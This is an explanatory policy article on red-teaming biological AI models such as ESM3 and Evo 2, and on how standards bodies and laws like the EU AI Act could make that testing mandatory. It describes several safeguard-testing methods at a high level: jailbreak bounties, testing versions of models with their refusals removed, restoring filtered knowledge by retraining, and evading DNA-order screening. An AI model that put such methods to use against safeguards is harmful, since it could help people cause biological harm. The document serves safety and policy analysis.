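# Mandatory Red-Teaming of Biological AI Models: Standards Bodies and Legal Mandates

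## What biological AI models are and what red-teaming one involves

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts the properties of biological material or designs new material. Researchers use these models to find disease-causing mutations, design enzymes and look for new medicines. Some of the same abilities might help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous, so some developers and outside researchers test whether the models can be misused. In red-teaming, one such test, people or programs act as an adversary and try to get harmful output or capability out of a model.

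Most of this testing is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the US Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI, in biology or elsewhere, by mid-November 2026. Whether governments will require red-teaming of biological models is a separate question from whether they should. The first depends on bills, agencies and political will. The second depends on how much danger the tests can find, how much they burden researchers, and whether a legal duty placed elsewhere would prevent more harm. On the second question, some writers would require testing by law, others want standards bodies to settle first how to measure the risk, and others would place the legal duties elsewhere, such as on the companies that make synthetic DNA.

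### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes text and returns text. It does many kinds of tasks, including biological ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how biologists use these models to retrieve and combine scientific information, help plan experiments, write code and help with troubleshooting. The usual worry is that they could give a person with little training help that once required an expert.

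Biological AI models work with biological data. ESM3, a protein model, represents a protein by its sequence (the chain of amino acids), its structure (the shape into which the chain folds) and its function. The developers turned all three into tokens, the discrete units on which language models operate. They then hid some of the tokens for each of billions of proteins and trained the model to fill in the gaps. A user supplies what she knows, perhaps part of a sequence or a keyword for the protein's function, and leaves the rest for the model to fill in. The model returns a protein as either a sequence of amino acids or a set of three-dimensional coordinates, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), and the user can refine the design over several rounds.

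In *ESM3*, the model's developers at Biohub describe prompting it with the structure of a few parts of green fluorescent protein, a molecule that biologists use to see other proteins inside cells. They tested a first batch of 96 designs in the laboratory, picked a dim one that differed greatly from any protein in nature, and generated 96 more from it. The brightest of the second batch glowed about as strongly as natural fluorescent proteins, although its sequence was only 58% similar to that of the nearest known one.

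Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built the genome model Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities, and trained it on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that it learns by predicting the next nucleotide in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Given a stretch of DNA up to a million nucleotides long, Evo 2 can make a prediction about that stretch or generate new DNA that continues it. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 sorted harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy.

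After further training on the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, the model can also write phage genomes. Researchers tested 285 of its designs, and 16 produced working phages. The developers hope later designs will treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The distinction between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear because software agents built on language models can now operate biological tools for a user. But the two kinds still take different inputs and produce different outputs, which matters a lot for testing.

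### Dual use

Both kinds of model are dual-use, meaning that the same capability can help or harm. The companies BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier model of the ESM family to the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Biohub says that the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A health agency could use such predictions as a warning, but someone planning harm might use them to choose a dangerous variant. Rivera (2025) points out in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that training data can be dual-use too, such as data on how viruses cause disease. Because of this overlap, restrictions meant to prevent harm can also limit beneficial uses. The Congressional Research Service adds that the overlap makes the risks hard to evaluate.

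How close a computer design comes to a weapon is disputed. Chan and colleagues describe a series of separate achievements, from predicting a protein's structure, through designing a working protein and writing a whole genome, to making an organism with hazardous properties. They found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen from end to end and confirmed it by experiment. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers went further and argued that a design is not a hazard until somebody makes it. Rivera agrees with them on the biology, and grants that a sequence on a screen harms nobody, but disagrees about where the first check should go. He argues that better models could soon produce designs that need much less trial and error, and that it is better to catch a threat at the design stage than to wait until someone has made it.

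### Four kinds of test

A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do, whether or not anyone is trying to misuse it. Typically the tester sets tasks with known answers and scores the results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an example from OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models. In Bio-Probe, the model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The BRCA1 test of Evo 2 has the same form. When the concern is misuse, Chan and colleagues want evaluators to measure abilities such as generating hazardous sequences, predicting virulence and evading the checks that DNA makers run on orders.

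**Red-teaming** tests what an adversary could get from a model. The tester has a goal and changes tactics as the model responds, so the exercise can find problems that nobody thought to put on a fixed list of questions. Because the tester adapts, the exercise is also harder to repeat than a fixed test, and two teams of different skill can reach different verdicts on the same model.

A **safeguard test** examines the barriers around a capability, such as refusals, filters, deliberate gaps in the training data, and limits on access. In the latest of its competitions of this kind, OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past ChatGPT's biological safeguards in general rather than on one question. If nobody wins, that is evidence about the safeguards but not about what the model could do without them.

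An **uplift study** measures how much a model improves people's performance. Researchers give one group a model and another group only the resources they would otherwise have, then compare how well the groups do the same tasks. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, define uplift as enabling people "to perform better than with internet-only resources". The tasks can be on a computer or at a laboratory bench, as in a randomised study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues review. The two settings have given rather different results. Uplift may also depend on the user's expertise. A virologist may gain mostly speed, while a person with some university biology may gain more than a complete novice because she can ask a precise question and judge the answer. Chan and colleagues therefore want studies to report uplift separately for each group of users.

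People in the field use these labels loosely. For instance, the research organisation RAND described one of its studies as red-teaming, but the study was designed as an uplift study. It compared attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant difference. If a law required "red-teaming" without defining it, a developer could choose among tests that measure different things.

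### Red-teaming a chatbot

A red-teaming exercise starts with a scenario that sets out who the adversary is, what he wants and what would count as an unacceptable answer. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI imagined someone without specialised knowledge who was at an early stage and looking for dangerous ideas to pursue. The developer then needs testers who can recognise a dangerous answer. For this, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science.

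The next choice is which version of the model to test. OpenAI used one it calls "railfree", which suggests a version without the usual refusals. This focuses the exercise on the model's underlying capability. If the experts had tested the public version, a harmless answer could have meant either that the model lacked the knowledge or that its safeguards had blocked a harmful answer.

The two experts then questioned the model with short, open-ended prompts, as the imagined adversary would, to try to draw out sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. They compared the answers with what they knew and wrote an internal report, in which they concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation." A developer who finds a dangerous capability ordinarily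 adds safeguards. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes testing first and adding safeguards afterwards as a common policy proposal for chatbots.

The exercise provides limited evidence because it had only two testers, its published verdict is one sentence, and outsiders know of it only through the developer, OpenAI, which describes it as a pilot. It does show what the method involves, though, and most of its parts depend on the model taking requests in ordinary language and giving answers that an expert can read.

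### Red-teaming a protein or genome model

A request to a chatbot usually gives some sign of the person's purpose, and developers train chatbots to refuse when that purpose looks harmful. Red-teamers spend much of their effort testing those refusals. A genome model receives a string of letters. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave Evo, the forerunner of Evo 2, part of a common bacterial gene and had it supply the rest, a task they call autocomplete. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker could enter the same string. Biological models "represent no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request", in the words of Chan and colleagues, so there is no refusal for a chatbot-style jailbreak to overcome. Refusals may be a poor guide to risk even when a language model writes the protein sequence. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark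 on which a model's refusals were a weak predictor of how risky its protein sequences were.

Developers therefore have to use safeguards outside the conversation: screening outputs, restricting who can use the model, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data. ESM3's developers also removed sequences of concern before training its open version.

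A tester first has to find out what such a model can predict or produce in the dangerous area as it stands. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a retrospective that the developers posted when *Nature* published their paper in 2026, reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions on human viruses, and that their red-teaming found its output for the proteins of disease-causing viruses to be "effectively random". *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes more generally from this result that training data shapes what a model can do, so outsiders who cannot inspect a developer's data will struggle to judge the model's capability.

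Red-teaming also involves testing whether someone could restore the missing knowledge. Scale AI, a company that studied this with two universities and two nonprofits, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model and that others can recover it. Arc Institute's finding applies only to Evo 2 as released, so a complete test would also cover what a modified copy could do.

Judging the output is harder too. An expert can usually tell whether a chatbot's answer is right by reading it, because the right answer is already known, but nobody can tell whether a new protein will work by reading its sequence. Even harmless designs have to be tested in the lab. The ESM3 developers tested two batches of 96 designs to get several fluorescent proteins about as bright as natural ones, and about 94% of the phage designs in the Evo 2 work failed. Testing a suspected pathogen this way would mean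 making it and studying it, which Halstead considers too dangerous and too costly.

Testers use substitutes, either scoring sequences by computer or running the experiment on something harmless. One evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra did both, with a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify three benign organisms that stood in for dangerous ones. Testers must then infer from the substitute what would happen with the real thing, and they cannot safely check that inference.

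Halstead's most fundamental objection is that a successful red-team test could produce a dangerous discovery. Most red-teaming of chatbots tests whether a non-expert can obtain information that experts already have, so a bad result reveals little that is new to science. A biological model might produce something that no one knew before. If a red team tested whether a model could design a more dangerous virus, and it could, the team would then have the design. This objection is a reason for caution in how people test, but it applies much less to tests that use only known sequences or harmless organisms.

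### Open weights and the hazard in publishing

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model through a hosted service can monitor inputs and outputs, limit use and withdraw access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Rivera writes that once a developer has released such a model, there is no effective way to monitor or control its use. Arc Institute released the weights, code and training data of Evo 2, and a year later it counted more than 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub. Biohub announces on its page open weights for a version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest of three sizes.

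Openness lets scientists check and build on one another's work, and many developers of these models are academics who consider it a basic norm. But testing an open-weight model has to happen before release to prevent harm, because once others have downloaded the model, its developers can only warn them and correct the next version. A company that finds a problem in a hosted chatbot can add a filter the same day.

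A thorough test report can itself be what biosecurity specialists call an information hazard, true information whose spread could help someone do harm. It may show which model is worth an attacker's time, which safeguard failed and what the model produced. OpenAI gave this reason for withholding the specific findings of its experts' exercise. According to Halstead, developers of biological models have also said they fear that careless evaluations could create "roadmaps for misuse". But if a developer publishes only the verdict, readers have to take it on trust. For the test to count as a check, someone outside the company has to see the details, and any rule that requires testing would have to specify who.

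Halstead suggests that governments list worrying capabilities and search the published literature for signs that existing models have them. This avoids part of the difficulty, because the review creates no new dangerous knowledge and needs no risky experiments. He would still keep the results confidential, because compiling scattered findings draws attention to them. The method only covers models that have already been released, so it can't stop the release of an open-weight model.

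## How a standard, a measurement framework and a legal mandate differ

A test of a biological model produces a result, such as the share of attempts in which the model's safeguards failed. Before anyone can use that result to decide whether the developer may release the model, people have to agree on how to run the test and what to report, and someone with authority has to decide which results are unacceptable. Measurement frameworks, standards and legal mandates each cover a different part of this process.

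A **measurement framework** is an agreed account of what to measure, how to measure it and how to estimate the uncertainty of the result. It produces a number with a range around it, but doesn't define what counts as a good or bad result. For example, in February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of statistical methods for AI tests. As NIST's *New Report* explains, the methods separate a language model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its likely accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without specifying which they mean. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain, so the difference between two models may be statistically significant on the test but not on the wider population.

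A **standard** sets out how to conduct an evaluation and report the results. For a red-teaming exercise, it could specify which version of the model to test, how many attempts to make, who is qualified to judge the output and what to disclose afterwards. A voluntary NIST draft of this kind, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to choose a test that fits the question, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results.

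A **mandate** is a legal duty. It specifies who must test and when, what result is unacceptable, which authority enforces the duty and what happens to a developer who breaches it.

One document can serve more than one of these functions. A standard usually includes a measurement method and may recommend a limit, and a statute can specify a full test procedure. The distinction is still useful because a proposal can serve one function well and leave out the others.

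### A worked example

In an invented example, a country's law lets a model's biological safeguards fail at most 25% of the time. A laboratory makes 60 attempts to get past a new model's safeguards and succeeds in 12, so the measured failure rate is 20%. Sixty attempts are only a sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to about 32%. If the laboratory repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true failure rate.

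| Element of the case | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| The quantity of interest is the rate at which safeguards fail | Measurement framework |
| The rate is 20%, with an interval of about 12% to 32% | Measurement framework |
| The laboratory makes 60 attempts on the version that the public will get | Standard |
| Two experts score each answer, and the report lists every failure | Standard |
| The developer must have the model tested before release | Mandate |
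| The limit is 25%, and a regulator can block a model that exceeds it | Mandate |
| What to do when the interval includes 25% | Nothing so far |

The result in the last row is inconclusive. The developer can point out that the measured rate of 20% is below 25%, but the regulator can rightly reply that the true rate might be 30%. More careful arithmetic on the same 60 attempts will not settle the disagreement.

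Measurement specialists call the missing piece a decision rule. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, defines it as a documented rule for how to account for uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The simplest rule, simple acceptance, compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the interval at that stage. Under this rule the model passes. According to the guide, the chance of a wrong decision near the limit can be as high as 50%, so people who use simple acceptance usually also cap the measurement uncertainty.

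Under a stricter rule called guarded acceptance, an item passes only if its measured value is below the limit by a safety margin. If the law required the whole interval to lie below 25%, the model could fail at most 8 of 60 attempts, so it would not pass with 12 failures.

Guarded rejection protects the party being measured, and authorities use it when they want clear evidence before penalising anyone. The guide gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should write a ticket only if the measured speed is about 107 km/h or more. Similarly, a regulator who wanted the whole interval for the failure rate to be above 25% before blocking a model would need at least 22 failures in 60.

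Any result from 9 to 21 failures therefore shows neither compliance nor a breach. A rule can provide a third outcome for such results. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation service for laboratories, includes a pressure test with the verdicts pass, fail and retest. In the invented case, if the failure rate stayed at 20%, the laboratory would need roughly 300 attempts to bring the top of the interval below 25%. That may be easy when a program sends prompts to a chatbot, but at a laboratory bench it would mean about as many trials as researchers ran in the work on Evo 2, where they tested 285 phage designs.

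The choice among these rules is political as well as technical. Guarded acceptance places the risk from measurement uncertainty on the developer, while guarded rejection places it on the public. OIML's guide calls the choice of limits "business or policy decisions" and leaves it open. The rule therefore belongs in the mandate or in a standard that the mandate names. But UKAS reports that many published standards contain no decision rule and many do not mention uncertainty at all, so a laboratory and its customer have to agree on a rule by contract. If the customer is a developer who wants to release a model, the developer could help choose how strictly to interpret its own result. UKAS also warns that a decision is "worthless" if nobody considers uncertainty at any stage.

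The example is simpler than most real tests. OIML's guide deals with a single quantity that has one true value, such as the length of a steel block. Red-teamers change tactics during a test, and an attacker would choose the requests most likely to work, so an average over 60 typical requests could understate the danger. For tests in other fields that don't produce a number, UKAS suggests controlling the conditions and checking the person who judges. In its example of a smell test, the examiner has to score at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency check. A red-teaming standard might similarly qualify testers by counting how many known weaknesses they find in sample models.

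### Who writes standards

NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary guidelines for the US government. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this for AI and tests models by agreement with their developers. In January 2026, CAISI released its draft on automated tests and gave the public 60 days to comment. CAISI's questions to the public included which of the listed practices were established and which were still emerging. The draft covers language models and the agents built on them. In it, CAISI asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to trade coverage by ExecutiveGov. Without those figures, an argument like the one about the 25% limit would not be possible. In a separate list of open questions, NIST observes that many reports comparing models ignore uncertainty.

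The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national members. *Developing Standards within ISO*, from ANSI, the American member, explains that an industry or other group usually takes a request to its national body, which passes it on to ISO. A technical committee of experts from industry, consumer associations, universities, nonprofits and governments then negotiates the scope, definitions and content, circulates and revises drafts, and votes. West's *Developing International Standards* quotes the two organisations' rules, under which consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", so a determined minority can delay a text that has enough votes to pass. The process takes three years on average, according to a guide from Enterprise Engagement, a business group. Committees also review standards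 periodically to keep up with technology, according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*.

The European Commission can ask two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write "harmonised" standards for a particular EU law. It did so in May 2023 for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the request. The rest were still in development. Arc Institute released Evo 2, a biological AI model, between the request and the first standard.

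Industry bodies can move faster because fewer parties have to agree. The Frontier Model Forum, which several large AI developers set up in 2023, publishes guidance on testing and safety practices. The drawback is that the companies write guidance for themselves. Formal standards bodies have a milder version of the same problem. ISO's old brochure *private standards* explains that the experts are "on loan" from the industries that asked for a standard and will later use it, though officials, academics and consumer groups may join them. The industry experts know how the products work, but they also have an interest in requirements that their employers can meet. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the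 AI standards are developed.

A standards body cannot fine a developer, inspect its training data or order it to run a test, so someone else has to make testing compulsory. According to *international organization for standardization*, a profile on the trade site WATTAgNet, ISO "does not regulate or legislate". CAISI is part of a government, but it still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

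### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The most direct way to make a standard mandatory is for a legislature to copy it into law or require compliance with it by name. In weights and measures, for example, OIML writes model regulations that specify how accurate certain measuring instruments must be and how to check them. Its member states undertake to implement these as far as possible, and once a state has done so, manufacturers of those instruments must comply. A legislature that refers to a standard has to choose between naming one edition, which will go out of date, and accepting whatever the latest edition requires, which gives part of its power to the committee that writes the standard. Either choice would be difficult for biological models, which change faster than standards do.

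EU law uses a softer method, the presumption of conformity. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that it complies. In *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian opinion piece in Digi.no, a member of the committee writing the AI standards calls them one useful tool among several and notes that the Act does not require certification against them. The presumption can also cover general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It points developers to the Code of Practice, which is voluntary and does not carry the presumption.

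A legal safe harbour protects developers who follow a named standard from some penalties or some kinds of lawsuit. This gives companies a strong reason to adopt the standard even though it is voluntary. It also makes a bad standard more harmful, since a developer could run a weak test, release a dangerous model and still be protected.

Governments can also make a specified test a condition of buying a product or awarding a research grant. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation in procurement. Purchasing rules influence companies that want to sell to the government. They have little effect on an academic group that gives its protein model away, but such a group often depends on grants, so funding conditions may reach developers that purchasing rules would miss.

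Licensing testers makes a standard binding on them directly and on developers indirectly. Laboratory accreditation shows how this can work. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets out how testing laboratories must show that they are competent and produce valid results, and accreditation bodies such as UKAS assess laboratories against it. A laboratory can operate without accreditation, but it loses business wherever a regulator or customer accepts only accredited results. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would license independent verifiers of AI models. Such a scheme needs a standard for verifiers to meet, and it would have little effect unless a rule or customer required developers to hire a verifier.

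### Liability and insurance

A standard can gain legal weight without new legislation, through the law of negligence. Someone who sues over harm must show, broadly, that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and thereby caused the harm. To decide what reasonable care is, a judge or jury would naturally look to a published standard. A developer who skipped a test that most of its peers run would have to explain why. Following the standard would give a developer a good argument, though usually not a complete defence, because a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

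Courts have begun to receive cases about AI, but those that settle give little guidance because they end without a ruling on how much care the companies should have taken. *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, an October 2026 paper from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, mentions a suit that partly blamed a chatbot for a teenager's death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it.

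Biological harm would be harder to litigate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes how one company may supply the model, another make the biological material and a third run the experiment. The developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project and the laboratory controls the work, but none of them sees the whole process. A release of an infectious agent could also begin in one country and harm people in several others, and some losses might appear late and without a clear cause. A plaintiff who cannot trace an outbreak to a particular design would struggle to show that a missing test caused it.

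Lawsuits also come after the harm. The threat of one can still deter carelessness, but damages beyond what the developer can pay add no further deterrence. A serious epidemic would lead to damages that bankrupt almost any developer. The deterrent is probably weakest for small academic groups that publish open weights, since they have few assets and no control over what others do with the model.

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to red-team their models long before any accident. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that insurers influence behaviour through the price of cover and the conditions they attach to it. An insurer could require red-teaming to a named standard before it covers a developer, or charge less to one that has done it. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and nobody has a record of losses from AI-designed pathogens. Without one, an insurer might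 exclude the risk or cap cover at a modest sum, and neither would give developers much reason to test. Some developers may also carry no insurance for this kind of harm unless a law, a funder or a university requires it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the biosecurity, insurance and legal communities to work through these questions before an incident happens, but does not offer a finished scheme.

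### When one part is missing

A law can require a test that nobody has defined. Suppose the invented country kept its 25% limit but named no procedure. A developer could make ten easy attempts, record no failures and report a perfect score. The 95% interval for 0 failures in 10 still reaches about 28%, so the result would not show that the model met the limit. A regulator who doubted the result would have no agreed test to check it against.

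The EU set legal duties for AI before the supporting standards were finished. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. That year the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the unfinished standards, and also to member states that had not yet named enforcement authorities. When the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that companies and member states worried that neither firms nor regulators were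 ready.

Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delayed rules do not apply retroactively, so a hiring system that goes on sale before the new date may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone alters it substantially. Critics told her that companies now have a reason to hurry their riskiest products to market, and some blame industry lobbying for the delay. Missing standards can't fully explain the postponement, since the Act lets companies show compliance without them. But they did give the EU a respectable reason to postpone, and a legislature that required red-teaming of biological models before anyone had agreed on a test could end up in the same position. A gap in oversight would do more lasting damage with open-weight models, because a later rule cannot recall them.

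When a standard has no legal duty behind it, its failures are harder to see. Developers can follow all of NIST's draft, only the convenient parts, or none of it. In the invented case, the developer with 12 failures in 60 could keep the result private and release the model without breaking any rule. Careful developers might test anyway, but careless ones pose the most danger to the public. A voluntary standard still lets willing developers produce comparable results, and it gives a future legislature a tested standard to refer to.

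Lawmakers sometimes support standards without creating a legal duty. The US House science committee passed the SCALE Biology Act, a bill to improve measurement and standards in biotechnology through NIST's work with industry and researchers. The bill's highlights in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation* include no requirement to test a model. If the bill becomes law, it could help scientists agree on how to measure a biological model's abilities, but Congress would still have to decide who must measure them.

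## What the law requires today

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to red-team an AI model, but that duty applies to the most capable general-purpose models and probably not to biological AI models such as ESM3. The United States had a federal reporting rule with a special threshold for biological models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and federal policy now depends on developers' consent. A few US states regulate the largest AI developers. The UK and China have binding laws on dangerous biological work, but neither country clearly requires anyone to test a biological model for misuse.

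### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (roughly, one of the most advanced general-purpose models, whose failures or misuse could harm people on a large scale). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute.

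The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also assess and mitigate those risks more broadly, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, says that providers should do the necessary evaluations, particularly before they first put the model on the market.

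Article 55 imposes a binding duty on a defined group of providers, with an authority to enforce it and penalties for violations. But it doesn't specify a test procedure or a threshold for passing, and it refers to standardised protocols for which no harmonised standard exists yet. Until the EU publishes one, providers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Providers that don't follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

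Developers who give their models away under open-source licences are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but the exemption ends once a model has systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The developer of an open-weight model in this class therefore has the same testing duty as the developer of a hosted one. People who modify a model after release become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Someone who restored dangerous biological knowledge to a model with a modest amount of extra training would normally stay well below that threshold, and so would not have a provider's duty to test the altered copy.

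### What the Code of Practice adds on biological risk

The safety chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out a process for complying with Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic has signed, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, but Meta declined, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hopkins notes in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that the Code recognises both that a model could make attacks more common and that it could make a given attack much worse. The first concern applies mostly to chatbots and the second mostly to biological models.

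For each risk, a company writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples of suitable tests include red-teaming, human uplift studies, question sets, simulations and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which stand in for tests on secret information. The Code also requires some open-ended testing to look for unexpected capabilities.

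To decide what is acceptable, the company defines risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model hasn't reached. For instance, a company might set a tier at the point where novices complete a benign laboratory task much more often with the model than with the internet alone. It then has to leave a safety margin in case testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, the model improves after the test, or someone bypasses its safeguards. This is a form of guarded acceptance, except that the company sets both the limit and the margin and only has to justify them.

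If the risk is too high, the company must not proceed as planned. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, given how the company releases it. Resistance to retraining is hard to achieve for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them in private.

The Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model in addition to the company's own staff, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions: a company can skip outside evaluation if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second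 exception could matter a lot in biology, where few people have the expertise, the security arrangements and the time.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. A company could often make that argument about biological findings, sometimes correctly. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, receives the company's full, unredacted safety framework, while the public gets a summary. This partly settles who should see results that are too sensitive to publish.

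### What the Commission can enforce

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office offered to work with companies that had signed the Code and to treat those that had not fully complied as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

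The Commission needs biological expertise to use these powers well, and it has started contracting for it. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity nonprofit, announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. If these evaluations work, the AI Office could use them to check companies' claims independently.

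For now, the assessment of biological risks from AI models depends mainly on what companies choose to measure. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate these risks, how they document them and what they tell the AI Office. It describes three problems that result.

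The most basic problem is that regulators can't easily compare companies' results, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If one company reports that its model raised novices' success by 10 percentage points over internet search, and another reports a gain of 5 points over its own previous model, the second model could easily be the more dangerous, since the previous model may already have given novices a large advantage. Without a common baseline, the AI Office can't tell which model is more dangerous.

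GovAI also finds that evaluations have concentrated on the public version of a model. Companies give less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which vetted users such as vaccine researchers may get capabilities that the public version blocks. Testing the public version reveals little about what happens if one of those users misuses the model or loses control of an account. Finally, the AI Office has limited information about how companies monitor and respond to new biological findings, before and after a model's release.

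The report makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include a standard format for reporting uplift, separate evaluation of trusted access, and a named response for each capability threshold, so that a company decides in advance what it will do when its model crosses one. Some of these changes would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI isn't a complete outsider, because it belongs to the same consortium as SecureBio, but the problem it describes follows fairly directly from the Code's text. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods without specifying them, which allows testing to improve with the science but also lets a company choose the test that makes its model look safest.

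### ESM3 under the AI Act

These requirements apply only to models that the Act classifies as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* works through the classification of ESM3, a protein model, and concludes that the Act does not currently regulate it meaningfully.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, since other software can use its predictions to rank, design or monitor proteins. Whether it meets the first two is uncertain. ESM3 can write new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that would fold into a given structure, annotate functions and refine designs over several rounds. These tasks are distinct but all concern proteins, and the Act doesn't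 say whether generality within one field is enough.

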